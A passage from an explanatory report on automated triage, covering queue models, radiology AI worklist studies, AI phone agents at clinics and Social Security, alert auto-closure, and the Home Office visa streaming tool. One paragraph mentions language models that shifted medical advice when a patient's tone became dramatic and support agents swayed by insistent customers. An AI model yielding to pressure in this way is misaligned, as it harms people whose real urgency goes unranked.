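The loss also grows with the share flagged, since *W*<sub>2</sub> equals *W* divided by 1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>. The next table compares three tools from earlier sections in the same queue at a load of 0.9. DWP's figures assume that one message in a hundred is urgent, and the figures for the other two tools come from the test on 2,000 patient messages.

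| Tool | Share flagged | Recall | Wait if flagged | Wait if missed | Average urgent wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 90 |
| DWP's journal software | 5% | 80% | 9 | 94 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 30% | 10 | 103 | 76 |
| Logistic regression, low cut-off | 91% | 97% | 50 | 503 | 64 |

The low cut-off missed only 5 of 165 hazards, but in a clinic that reads every flagged message first, each of those five would wait more than eight hours. The nurse reaches the unflagged messages only when no flagged message is waiting, which rarely happens with 91% flagged.

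### Busy departments gain most

The best evidence from real queues comes from radiology, where computers record when staff finish each report. Software checks new scans for signs of one dangerous condition, such as a blood clot in the lung, and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates this software, have built queue models to predict how much time it saves. Thompson, Levine and colleagues concluded in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) that the software saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments.

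Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, 2025) checked a model of this kind against 11,252 scans for lung clots at one academic hospital. The table gives the average minutes from scan to first report for patients who had a clot.

| | Before the software | After | Observed saving | Saving the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 | 29.6 |
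| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (could be chance) | 2.1 |

A new scan of any kind arrived every 2.2 minutes on average in work hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. Each scan took about six minutes to read, so three radiologists would have been busy about 95% of the time in work hours and 64% otherwise. The difference in time saved is consistent with the queue formulas.

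The agreement between the model and the data is somewhat less convincing because the timestamps did not show how many radiologists were available. Staff said three or four. The model matches the data with three, but with four it predicts a saving close to zero in work hours. The team also discarded 5,327 of the 16,579 scans because the hand-entered scan time was later than the report time. The study compares two periods, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed to the difference.

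Still, this sensitivity to staffing would explain why earlier studies disagree. Of the studies of suspected lung clots that Thompson and colleagues list, one found a clear saving of 12 minutes, and two found savings of 7 and 8 minutes that could have been due to chance. For clots found on scans done for another reason, one study found that the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes. Another found no significant change.

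Other large reductions in waiting time come from places where scans used to wait a long time. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a hospital where the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19. *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* describes a simulation in which sorting cut the reporting delay for critical X-rays from 11.2 days to 2.7.

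The other patients in the lung-clot study probably waited only slightly longer. Clots appeared in only about 0.3% of the scans on those radiologists' lists, and by the study's figures the software would have flagged about 0.5%. By the formula for unflagged requests, everyone else would have waited less than 1% longer.

### Urgent conditions the software does not look for

The FDA has cleared more than 87 of these scan-sorting devices, and most look for a single condition. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) examines how the devices affect waiting times for patients with an urgent condition other than the one being looked for.

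Researchers simulated one radiologist reading brain scans. One AI tool looked for blocked arteries and another for a type of bleeding called subdural haemorrhage. Neither looked for subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding that the researchers ranked as more urgent than subdural haemorrhage. Patients with the two covered conditions got their results sooner than they would have in arrival order, but those with subarachnoid haemorrhage waited significantly longer.

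With the study's inputs, a reading time of 30 minutes and a load of 0.8, the formulas for the nurse's queue give an average wait of 120 minutes when scans are read in arrival order. With both tools in use and all flagged scans in one group, patients with the covered conditions would wait a little under 40 minutes on average, and those with subarachnoid haemorrhage about 140.

Tests of the software's recall would not reveal this delay. A tool built to detect subdural haemorrhages makes no error when it leaves a subarachnoid haemorrhage unflagged, and improving its recall would not help these patients. In the simulation, they did better when the subdural tool became less specific, because it then flagged some of their scans by mistake. A letter to DWP about an urgent problem outside the scanner's eight kinds of vulnerability is in a similar position.

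Mastrianni and colleagues also compared two ways of using several tools at once. Staff can read all flagged scans in order of arrival, or read those flagged for the most urgent condition first. Ranking by urgency saves more time for the most urgent condition and less for the others. It hardly changes the delay for patients no tool flags, since they come last either way. The researchers had no clinical data to confirm these results.

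### The longest waits

Averages can hide the patients who do worst. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020), Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues simulated about a million chest X-rays, using arrival and reporting times from a Hamburg university hospital. Their software looked for eight findings that two radiologists had ranked by urgency, with a collapsed lung at the top.

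The researchers tested the software at two settings. The first raised false alarms on 5% of X-rays without a collapsed lung and missed 18% of collapsed lungs. The second raised false alarms on 20% and missed 5%. They also tested the first setting with a maximum wait, after which an X-ray moved to the front of the list whatever the software had found. The table gives the time to a report in minutes.

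| Order of reading | Collapsed lung, average | Collapsed lung, longest | Normal X-ray, average | Normal X-ray, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival order | 80 | 890 | 80 | 940 |
| Software, few false alarms | 36 | 1,178 | 114 | 2,093 |
| Software, few misses | 37 | 1,293 | 102 | 2,094 |
| Software, few false alarms, maximum wait | 39 | 979 | 114 | 1,412 |
| Perfect software | 30 | 320 | 132 | 2,087 |

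Sorting more than halved the average wait for collapsed lungs, but the longest wait was almost five hours longer than in arrival order. The setting with fewer misses didn't shorten the longest wait. It left fewer collapsed lungs at the back of the list, but any that remained there had more false alarms ahead of them. Each "longest" figure comes from a single X-ray, so a gap as small as that between 1,178 and 1,293 may be chance.

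The maximum-wait rule was worthwhile here because it cut the longest wait for a collapsed lung by 199 minutes and added about three minutes to the average. The longest wait also fell for most other findings, but it stayed well above the longest wait in arrival order. For lung congestion, it fell from 2,018 minutes to 1,357, compared with 916 in arrival order.

### What it costs to protect the unflagged

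An organisation can protect missed cases by limiting how long any request waits, raising a request's priority as it waits, or reserving some staff time for unflagged requests. None of these makes the staff faster, so flagged requests wait longer. In the nurse's queue, where a fifth of messages are flagged, cutting the average unflagged wait by one minute adds four minutes to the average flagged wait.

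A maximum wait does little to reduce the advantage of flagged messages if few messages reach it. At a load of 0.9, about 8% of messages would wait more than four hours even in arrival order, so a four-hour limit would apply only occasionally. At 0.98, about 61% would, so most unflagged messages would pass the limit and move to the front, and flagged messages would lose much of their advantage. The limit also can't guarantee that anyone is seen in time, because a message at the front still needs a free nurse.

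With rising priority, each message earns points while it waits and the nurse takes the one with the most. Flagged messages earn points faster. If *k* is the unflagged rate divided by the flagged rate, and *r*<sub>2</sub> is the load from unflagged messages, the average waits are

$$W_2 = \frac{W}{1 - r_1(1-k)}, \qquad W_1 = W - r_2(1-k)\,W_2$$

Setting *k* to 0 gives strict priority, and setting it to 1 gives arrival order. The table shows average waits in minutes at a load of 0.9, with 20% flagged and 80% recall.

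| Rule | Flagged | Unflagged, including missed cases | Average urgent wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 11 | 110 | 31 |
| Flagged messages earn points five times as fast | 29 | 105 | 45 |
| Flagged messages earn points twice as fast | 54 | 99 | 63 |
| Arrival order | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Letting flagged messages earn points five times as fast as unflagged ones, instead of giving them strict priority, shortens the longest waits for unflagged messages. An unflagged message that has waited 100 minutes gives way only to flagged messages that have waited more than 20, so a run of new flags can't keep pushing it back. On average, though, flagged messages wait 18 minutes longer than under strict priority, and unflagged ones wait only five minutes less. Whether shortening the longest waits justifies adding 14 minutes to the average urgent wait depends on how harm grows with delay. If an urgent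 message that the system failed to flag is fairly safe for two hours and in serious danger after six, a fixed limit on waiting time would probably protect it while adding less to the average urgent wait.

Reserved time might mean that the nurse takes one unflagged message after every two flagged ones. A flagged message with four others ahead of it would then wait for two extra messages, or 20 minutes. This would rarely happen in the example queue, where on average only 0.2 flagged messages are waiting and the nurse usually gets to the unflagged ones anyway. Reserved time matters most when flagged messages alone would fill the day, because under strict priority nobody would then read the unflagged ones, and low priority would be hard to distinguish from refusal.

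### When the order is not the bottleneck

Reading a scan sooner helps a patient only if the next step also happens sooner. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a randomised trial, *LungIMPACT*, that tested this on 93,326 chest X-rays requested by primary care clinics. Software analysed all of them but moved suspicious X-rays up the list only on randomly chosen days.

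The median time to a follow-up CT scan was 53 days both with and without prioritisation. Among people who had the scan within two weeks, the median was eight days in both groups. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without. The likely explanation is that time on the X-ray list was only a small part of the wait, so moving up the list made little difference to patients who then needed a CT appointment. The trial is much stronger evidence than before-and-after comparisons because the days on which X-rays were prioritised were chosen at random.

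A Singapore hospital had a much larger drop in turnaround time, but probably not because of sorting. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in arrival order. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays again, this time with software sorting the list and drafting the reports. Average turnaround fell from 876 minutes to 82.

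Turnaround fell in every category, including normal X-rays at the bottom of the list, which went from 826 minutes to 88. Sorting alone should have made those wait longer. Sridharan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the drafting tool, which cut the median time to write a report from two minutes to 32 seconds. The turnaround figures count from the start of the radiologist's session, not from the X-ray, so they don't measure how long patients waited.

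In a busy queue, shortening handling time can reduce waits more than sorting does. If the nurse spent an average of eight minutes on each message instead of ten, the load would fall from 0.9 to 0.72 and the average wait in arrival order from 90 minutes to 21. Urgent messages would wait less than the 31 minutes they average under strict priority with 80% recall, and nobody would wait longer. This works only if the faster handling is as good as the slower handling.

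### Nurses with a second opinion

Emergency departments decide the order in which patients are seen and also sort them into different streams of care. The decision tool used in three US departments, described earlier, estimates each patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission to hospital. It uses age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint, existing medical problems and how the patient arrived. The tool recommends triage level 1 or 2 if the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, and otherwise uses the chance of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5.

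In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues compared the six months before each department introduced the tool with the six months after. The share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%, according to the economic follow-up, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*. Patients at level 3 typically wait longest. Departments often send patients at levels 4 and 5 to a fast track, where staff can treat them without a bed.

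Patients who leave the queue for a bed stop delaying the people behind them, which probably explains the shorter stays better than any change in the order of the queue does. The three departments also handled 9.6% more visits without extra staff or space, but it's unclear how much of the increase the tool made possible, since demand may have grown anyway. The study ran between 2020 and 2023, when the pandemic was changing emergency care. The six months before a launch and the six months after it also cover opposite halves of the year, so seasonal differences could have affected the results.

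It is also unclear whether the tool improved nurses' judgement. Nurses who usually agreed with the tool generally outperformed the tool alone, and those who rarely agreed always did worse. Taylor and colleagues, quoted in Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), accept that the first group may simply have "possessed greater clinical acumen" and known when to agree. The researchers didn't follow patients after they left the emergency department, so the study can't show whether the shift to lower levels harmed anyone later.

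Shorter queues can also be misleading if people give up. Ashour and El-Banna report that remote triage, in which a clinician assesses patients by phone or video, cut the time to a clinical assessment by 15% to 40% across studies, and the share of patients who left without being seen by two to eight percentage points. When fewer people leave, the patients behind them wait longer. A department that measured only the average wait of patients it treated would miss part of the benefit, and would leave out the time other patients waited before giving up.

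### Who decides what counts as urgent

The best order for a queue depends on what the organisation wants to minimise. Suppose that delaying request A does 6 units of harm a minute and delaying request B does 4, but A takes ten minutes to handle and B takes five. Taking A first makes B wait ten minutes, which does 40 units of harm. Taking B first makes A wait five minutes, which does 30. If the aim is to minimise total harm, B should go first, although A is more urgent.

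Itai Gurvich and Jan Van Mieghem, professors of operations at Northwestern University, applied the idea of waiting costs to chest X-rays. Kellogg Insight's *AI takes on triage* describes how they compared two models. One diagnosed the patient and then looked up the priority for that diagnosis. The other predicted the priority directly from the image, to minimise the cost of making the wrong patient wait. The direct model significantly reduced the total cost of waiting, but it gives staff no diagnosis to check the ranking against.

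The answer also depends on who reports how urgent a request is, and senders have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the nurse in the example queue gave priority to any message marked urgent, and the share of senders marking their messages rose from 20% to 60%. Those senders would wait 20 minutes instead of 11, and the rest would wait 196 instead of 110. Whatever the others did, each sender would still wait far less by marking a message urgent, so the share would keep rising until everybody did it and waited 90 minutes again. In the meantime, people who understated a real emergency would be harmed most.

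People have an incentive to exaggerate how urgent their request is, but evidence on how often they do is limited. Baltruschat and colleagues note that the urgency doctors give when they order a scan is often incomplete, or a vague label such as "ASAP" or "STAT", so it is a poor guide to which scans to read first even when no one exaggerates. A patient can't exaggerate what a scan shows, but a written message contains only what the sender chose to write. Earlier sections described language models that changed their medical advice when a patient's tone became more dramatic, and support agents that wrongly handed tickets to staff when customers kept demanding a person. Neither experiment involved people trying to jump a queue, but both suggest that insistence can influence software's decisions.

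Firms can also rank people by their value to the business. Airlines, for example, advertise dedicated phone lines for their most frequent flyers. The same queue formulas apply whatever the reason for the priority. If a caller's value is unrelated to how urgent the call is, urgent callers as a group gain nothing, just as when flags are given at random.

When a company advertises a priority line, customers at least know that it exists and how to get it. Ranking callers by a hidden score silently deprioritises some of them. The emergency departments' tool doesn't use insurance or ability to pay to estimate risk, so a patient's level there doesn't depend directly on how much the hospital expects to earn.

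## Requests that never reach a person

Some requests leave the queue without anyone reading or hearing them. Software may answer the sender and end the exchange, software may close the request, or the sender may give up. All three shorten the queue, and they can look much the same in an organisation's records.

### When software answers

Duke Cancer Institute's voice agent, Sage, takes details from callers and filters out requests that aren't clinical. Hughes reported a drop in the share of calls going directly to triage nurses, and *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) reports that it fell from 75% to 26% in the pilot. Duke is now extending the agent to all eight of its locations, which is projected to save triage staff 7,200 hours a year.

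These figures show how many calls the agent kept away from nurses, but not how many of those calls a nurse should have taken. Duke does not appear to have published that number. Some of the callers may have reached a nurse later, since the figures cover only calls that go directly to one.

Yesil, a physician, points out that a low-grade fever in a chemotherapy patient can signal a life-threatening infection. A patient might mention the fever only in passing, as the reason for moving an appointment. If the agent moves the appointment and ends the call, the patient has what they asked for and the call looks like a success.

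Even a low error rate could matter. If each call kept from a nurse would have taken ten minutes, 7,200 hours is about 43,000 calls a year. If one in 500 of those involved a symptom that a nurse should have heard about, that is about 86 calls a year. Duke could look for such errors by comparing how many urgent symptoms nurses hear about per 1,000 calls to the line before and after the agent was introduced. If the agent removes only scheduling and paperwork, that rate should stay the same while the nurses' calls fall by two-thirds. If the rate falls, some patients with urgent symptoms are probably no longer reaching a nurse.

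*Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that Amazon's phone agents can now handle a patient's whole call, even if it involves several tasks or comes outside working hours. An Amazon director said that health systems attribute up to 60% of patients' calls to routine matters such as appointments and refills. But a routine request can have a worrying cause. For example, someone who asks for painkillers two weeks early may be in much more pain than before.

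Some systems go further and advise patients about their symptoms. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* tested one on simulated cases, against limits the researchers had set in advance. The system stayed within the limit for recommending more care than a patient needed. It failed both limits for recommending too little, one for cases that needed urgent clinician follow-up and one for cases that needed less urgent follow-up. Recommending too little care is the worse error when no nurse checks the advice, because a patient told they can manage at home has no reason to ring again.

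### When software closes an alert

Software can also close alerts on behalf of security teams and banks. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on using language models for security alerts, describes AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past decisions and imitates them, closing alerts that look harmless and escalating critical ones. According to *CORTEX*, such systems have been reported to cut workload meaningfully, with low false-negative rates.

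A false-negative rate can be a share of all real attacks or a share of the alerts the software closes, and a buyer should ask for the first. Real attacks, as noted earlier, can make up as little as 0.01% of a security centre's alerts. On a day with 100,000 alerts, a volume within the range that *The Exclusion Ratchet* cites for one centre, ten would be real. Software that closed 60,000 alerts at random would close about six of the ten, yet 99.99% of its closures would be correct. Software that closed only one real attack among the 60,000 would be far better, but its share of correct closures would be barely higher, at 99.998%.

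That share is hard to establish when a system is trained and tested on analysts' past decisions. As with DWP's journal software, a mistake the analysts regularly made counts as a correct answer.

Figures from live systems often cover only the alerts that people saw. *ADR* (2026) describes a deployed system that monitors AI agents inside a company. Two automated stages pick out suspicious sessions and send them to analysts, who judged 34% to be real threats and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly by the company's own security testers. These percentages don't measure how many attacks the automated stages missed.

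When a team writes an exception into a detection rule, activity that fits the exception never creates an alert. Staff then have no record to reopen, as they would with a closed alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* points out that the danger depends on whether an attacker can arrange to fit the exception. An attacker can fit an exception for a certain file name just by renaming a file, but needs write permission to fit one for programs in a protected system folder. The paper cites researchers who built evasions for widely used detection rules and defeated nearly half of the rules in a live company network.

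Software can also learn from the alerts it closes. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes systems that feed confirmed false alarms back into their rules, so that fewer similar alerts appear. The survey found no standard way to do this that outsiders can audit, and warns that suppression may gradually spread or that attackers may deliberately create blind spots. Leaving every alert open isn't safe either. *CORTEX* cites the breach of the retailer Target, where warnings from a security product went unnoticed among the many other alerts.

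Banks can treat alerts about suspicious payments in the same way. A rule raises an alert, such as when a customer makes several cash deposits just below the amount that the bank must report. A model trained on past investigations then scores each alert, and the bank closes those with low scores or sets them aside until the same customer triggers another. A customer who loses money to fraud will usually complain, so the bank learns that it wrongly closed an alert. Money laundering produces no such complaint, and banks publish little about how many real cases they find among low-scoring alerts.

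### Callers who give up

Some family doctors' surgeries in England now use a phone system called Emma, made by QuantumLoopAI. It answers every call at once, asks why the person is ringing, and writes up the answers as a request that surgery staff read. A request reaches a person unless the caller hangs up before finishing the questions.

In August 2026 several news outlets reported findings from Healthwatch Rotherham, a local patients' watchdog, that Emma had trouble with Yorkshire accents and speech impediments. One patient, quoted in Landymore's *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (2026), could never make it understand and "ended up just hanging up". The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* describes a woman whose speech was fragmented after a stroke. She could use only one hand to manage the phone, so she relied on speakerphone, but the system asked her to turn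 it off. She moved to another practice, and her old practice has since withdrawn the system. QuantumLoopAI says it trained Emma on a wide range of accents and dialects.

The fullest account is Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026). One patient needed to see a doctor that day, but the surgery's app had offered an appointment a week away, so she rang. She was in serious pain, and the phone system kept repeating itself and couldn't understand her, which left her in tears. After she explained her symptoms, it told her to go to an emergency department. She hung up, and the surgery's figures count the call as answered.

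Nobody seems to know how often patients give up before reaching a person. Healthwatch Doncaster says that almost no surgery counts them, and that people mostly contact a watchdog when something has gone wrong. It also heard from many patients, especially younger ones, who prefer Emma to the old phone queue. At one surgery that still uses the system, patients' main complaint had always been that they couldn't get through at all, so some must have been giving up before Emma arrived.

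Patients who can't get through the phone system often try another route. At one surgery they arrived before the doors opened at eight and took the same-day appointments while others were still answering Emma's questions. Aggression towards receptionists rose sharply, and the surgery more or less stopped booking same-day appointments in person. This removed the only route that had worked for people who couldn't manage the phone. The surgery has since turned Emma off.

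*Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, by the journalist Rory Cellan-Jones, describes a similar experience at a west London surgery. Its receptionists were fielding 350 to 400 calls a day, and five of the last six recruits had left. At first the AI system, Emma, ended the rush at 8 a.m., when 25 people used to ring at once. But it turned "Peter" into "Pizza", and when a patient asked for medication it didn't ask which one, so staff had to ring back. Frustrated patients learned to make Emma transfer them to a receptionist. The phone queues returned, people began turning up in person, and the surgery gave the supplier notice.

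Some of the trouble comes from settings that surgeries control, such as how many times a caller must ask for a person before the system transfers them, and what happens to a caller who has no smartphone. Surgeries can also keep a list of phone numbers whose calls always go straight to staff. Practice managers told Healthwatch Doncaster that this list was among their most valuable tools, but hardly any patients know it exists, and some surgeries accept requests to join it only by e-mail or online form.

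Supplier guarantees do little to protect these callers. NHS North East London (2026) sensibly advises practices to seek assurances such as 99.9% uptime during surgery hours and to plan for outages, but a system could have perfect uptime and still misunderstand one caller in ten.

### What Social Security's phone figures leave out

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, publishes more about its phone line than most organisations do. The line's software answers 74 common questions and completes some simple requests. The agency's auditor, its Office of the Inspector General, reported on the line in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (December 2025).

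The agency served 68 million callers in the year to September 2025, 65% more than in the year before. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000. Over the year that was about 35 million calls, or half the total. Employees handled about 33 million, answering 9.3 million from people who waited on the line and returning another 23.8 million. Subtracting automated calls from the previous year's total leaves about 38 million for employees. Automation therefore accounts for the whole increase, and employees seem to have served several million fewer callers. The auditors did not check the earlier year's data, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

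The agency knows less about whether automation helped. Of the callers who answered its post-call survey, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. But it doesn't offer the survey to people who never speak to an employee. They can only leave feedback on its website.

Another 25 million calls ended without any service. Some callers hung up while waiting, some missed their callback, some met a message telling them to ring later, and some had asked for a callback that staff had not made by the end of the day, when the agency cancels any that remain. One person may account for several of these calls. None of them counts towards the published waiting time, and callers who accept a callback when the system first offers one count as having waited zero minutes. For September 2025 the auditors' figures were:

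| Measure | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Published average time to answer | 7 |
| Average wait of callers who stayed on the line | 19 |
| Average wait for a callback | 62 |
| Average wait of callers who gave up | 22 |

Judging by the first two rows, a little over a third of the callers who reached an employee had stayed on the line. Waiting for a callback is easier than waiting on hold, but if the average wait included the actual time spent waiting for callbacks, it would be about 46 minutes instead of seven.

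The auditors concluded that service had improved and that the published figures were accurate, which they were by the agency's own definitions. Calls that ended in the queue without service fell from 3.4 million in January to 911,000 in September. Part of the improvement came from reassigning staff: in July the agency began moving about 1,000 field office employees a day onto the phones, and the published time to answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5.

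The Social Security Administration announced the audit in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) put more weight on the missing callers. Nextgov also reports that the agency no longer publishes one of the waiting times in the audit. The agency's commissioner told lawmakers that it had changed its measures to avoid discouraging people from calling.

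The Senior Citizens League's *Social Security Announces Service Improvements, But Questions Remain* quotes a harsher charge from former commissioner Martin O'Malley, who suspects that the agency treats a call as answered even if the caller hangs up on a recording, or if a chatbot goes in circles and then drops the call. The count of 25 million doesn't settle this, because it covers only people who had asked for an employee or found the lines full, and so leaves out anyone who gave up on the chatbot before asking.

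### Telling an answered caller from a lost one

Companies that sell phone software often quote a containment rate, the share of calls that end without a transfer to staff. The rate rises both when callers get an answer and when they give up and hang up. To tell these cases apart, an organisation has to find out what each caller did next.

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 calls in a week, each from a different patient. The software transfers 400 to staff, and the remaining 600 end without reaching a person, a containment rate of 60%. In 420 of the 600, the software completes a task, such as booking an appointment. The other 180 end partway through.

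| What the caller did next | Task completed (420) | Ended partway (180) |
|---|---|---|
| Rang again within seven days | 30 | 90 |
| Came to the desk or used the online form | 10 | 40 |
| Made no further contact | 380 | 50 |

On this evidence, the software may have dealt with 38% of callers (380), not 60%. Another 170 came back, and 50 disappeared. If staff ring those 50 and find that 20 still need an appointment, those 20 gave up while they needed help.

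Repeat contact is the easiest of these measures to collect, but people also ring again about something new, so the clinic needs to compare it with the repeat rate for calls that staff handled. It should count people as well as calls. One patient told Healthwatch Doncaster that Emma had failed to understand her answers on four separate calls, which would count as four answered calls even though her one request was never met. Social Security found in April 2025 that it had been making a related mistake by counting automated responses instead of calls.

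A low repeat rate can be a bad sign, because people who give up for good don't ring again. Records from other channels show some of these people. Surgeries told Healthwatch Doncaster that they were getting fewer calls while the front desk got busier, and that they had changed staff rotas to cope. A supplier that sees only the phone data would report the drop in calls as a success. The clinic should also look at emergency department visits and at patients who register elsewhere, as the woman who had had a stroke did.

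Follow-up calls are the only one of these checks that can find people who left no further trace. Staff should start with calls that ended partway, where lost requests are probably most common, but they should also ring some people whose task the software completed, in case they needed something else. A person should make these calls, and some patients will need a letter or a message through a relative instead, because they gave up over trouble with the phone.

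The clinic also needs the same measures from a matching period before the software arrived, when callers were giving up at engaged tones or on hold. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice*, for instance, compares December to February with March to May 2026. The researchers chose periods of almost equal length partly to limit seasonal effects, but one is winter and the other is spring.

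Alerts have no sender for staff to call. The closest equivalent of a repeat call is a new alert about the same machine or bank account within days of the first one being closed. Staff can also review a sample of closed alerts.

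## How a label changes the attention a case gets

Software labels many requests before a person sees them. The label can affect how senior the reviewer is, how many minutes they spend and whether a colleague checks the result, even if the reviewer is free to disagree with it. The best-documented example is the streaming tool that the UK Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to rate visa applications green, amber or red.

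Much of the public information about the tool comes from David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) covers two of the 16 centres that decided applications. The Home Office handled about 2.9 million applications in the year to March 2016, more than three quarters of them for visits.

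### How the tool chose a colour

Applicants filled in an online form, then gave their fingerprints and documents at a visa application centre. A clerk entered the application into the Home Office's system, and the tool worked through a series of yes/no questions about it. Each answer led to another question or to a colour. The Home Office didn't publish the questions, but in an invented example, the tool might check whether the applicant had visited Britain before and, if so, whether they had left on time, and rate the application green if both answers were yes.

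Green meant low risk, usually with evidence that the applicant had followed visa rules. Amber meant that the evidence was thin or evenly balanced. Red meant that the applicant's circumstances made a refusal more likely. An officer who opened a red application therefore knew, before reading it, that it had been rated more likely to be refused.

The Home Office based the questions on data about known abuses, such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas, and updated them with intelligence and feedback from officers. Staff in Croydon said that when someone temporarily deleted a single question, some applications that would normally have been rated green were rated amber and needed extra checks.

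### What each colour changed

Officers had a daily target for each colour. The table gives the targets for visit visas, with the minutes per application in a 7.5-hour day.

| Rating | Croydon, per day | Minutes each | Istanbul, per day | Minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super green | – | – | 100 | 4.5 |
| Green | 75 | 6 | 70 | 6.4 |
| Amber | 35 | 13 | 35 | 13 |
| Red | 25 | 18 | 30 | 15 |

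"Super green" was an extra rating in Istanbul for applicants with a proven record, such as earlier trips to Britain in similar circumstances. The Home Office thought these cases needed little or no judgement, so staff one grade below the usual officers could decide them. Croydon also trained some assistants to decide the lowest-risk applications, but gave them less training than full officers on some parts of the work.

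Amber and red applications got more scrutiny, which the Home Office called "enrichment". Staff might verify a bank statement, look up whether the applicant had left on time after an earlier trip, phone the employer, or interview the person in Britain who was paying for the visit.

The colours also determined which decisions managers reviewed. An officer who wanted to grant a red application needed a manager's approval first, and refusing a green one also counted as a departure from the norm. A decision that matched the colour needed no routine review. Managers could check random files afterwards, but those in Croydon told inspectors they were too short-staffed to do so.

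Staff had instructions not to keep copies of an applicant's documents when they granted a green application. One officer could therefore grant such an application in six minutes, leaving only the form and the officer's notes for anyone who checked it later.

A good argument for dividing time this way is that equal time would probably give a frequent business traveller more than they need and a complicated case too little. Under the Croydon targets, the visit applications that the centre decided in January and February 2017 would have taken about 4,070 hours. Red applications were 27% of the total but would have taken 47% of the time. Divided equally, those hours would have given each applicant about ten minutes.

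Officers sometimes had less than the target time. In late 2016, the Istanbul centre reported an average of 137 decisions per officer per day, or just over three minutes per decision. Senior managers said they had borrowed staff from elsewhere and that some people had probably worked slightly longer days.

### Grants and refusals by colour

Bolt's 2017 report gives the results for the same two months of Croydon visit applications.

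| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,560 | 3,662 | 6,421 |
| Granted | 96.36% | 81.08% | 48.59% |
| Refused | 3.64% | 18.92% | 51.41% |

Officers refused red applications about 14 times as often as green ones. These figures can't show whether the tool predicted refusals, caused them, or both. If officers who couldn't see the colour would also have refused 51% of the red applications, the colour made no difference to the total. If they would have refused 35%, the colour added about 16 percentage points. To find out, the Home Office could have hidden the colour on a random sample of applications and compared the results. Bolt doesn't mention any such test.

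Applications to settle in Britain, for example with a husband or wife, followed a different pattern. Over the same two months, Croydon granted 72.22% of its red settlement applications but only 62.5% of its amber ones. Officers had the same target of 12 settlement decisions a day whatever the colour, so a red rating did not give an application more time. Colour may matter most when it also affects how many decisions officers are expected to make each day, but the tool may instead have been worse at predicting settlement decisions. Bolt doesn't give the number of applications, so the gap could also be chance.

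### Why an officer might follow the colour

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to give too little weight to evidence that doesn't. A large unexplained deposit in a bank statement might look like borrowed money to an officer who has just seen a red rating, and like a bonus to one who has seen a green rating. A tight daily target makes this worse, because the officer has less time to find evidence that would change the first impression.

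Bolt worried mainly about green applications, because officers decided them fastest and nobody routinely checked the grants. The report warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool". Some later accounts present this risk as a finding. For example, UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) states that, according to the inspector, the tool "had become" one. The inspectors did not measure confirmation bias, and officers told them the rating was usually right but only a guide.

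Even an officer with no such bias had a reason to follow the colour, because disagreeing with it took more work. In the two months above, Croydon's officers refused about 490 green applications and granted about 3,120 red ones. If managers had reviewed all of these, the five managers would each have had about 18 a day on top of their other work. An officer with 25 red applications to decide by the end of the day had to get a busy manager's approval to grant one, but could refuse one without approval unless something else about the case called for a review.

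Officers sometimes recorded the colour rating instead of a reason for their decision. Inspectors read the notes on 40 visit visas that Croydon had granted and judged the notes on 25 of them incomplete or generic. Thirteen used nearly the same text, which recorded the green rating and the low risk and said the officer was satisfied, but did not mention the applicant's job, money or plans. Officers said they had local instructions to use this template, but the Home Office denied that any local guidance existed.

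In another file, a man living in Morocco had asked to visit his British wife for three months, and the tool rated his application amber. The officer granted the visa and noted that staff had completed the extra checks. When the inspectors asked which checks, the Home Office replied that nobody had carried out any. A manager who relied on the note would have thought the amber rating had worked as intended.

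The rating seemed to influence managers too. They told inspectors that it was only an indicator of risk, but they appeared to use it to defend particular decisions that inspectors disputed. Because the rating may have influenced those decisions, it can't serve as a check on them.

### Refusals and the list of suspect nationalities

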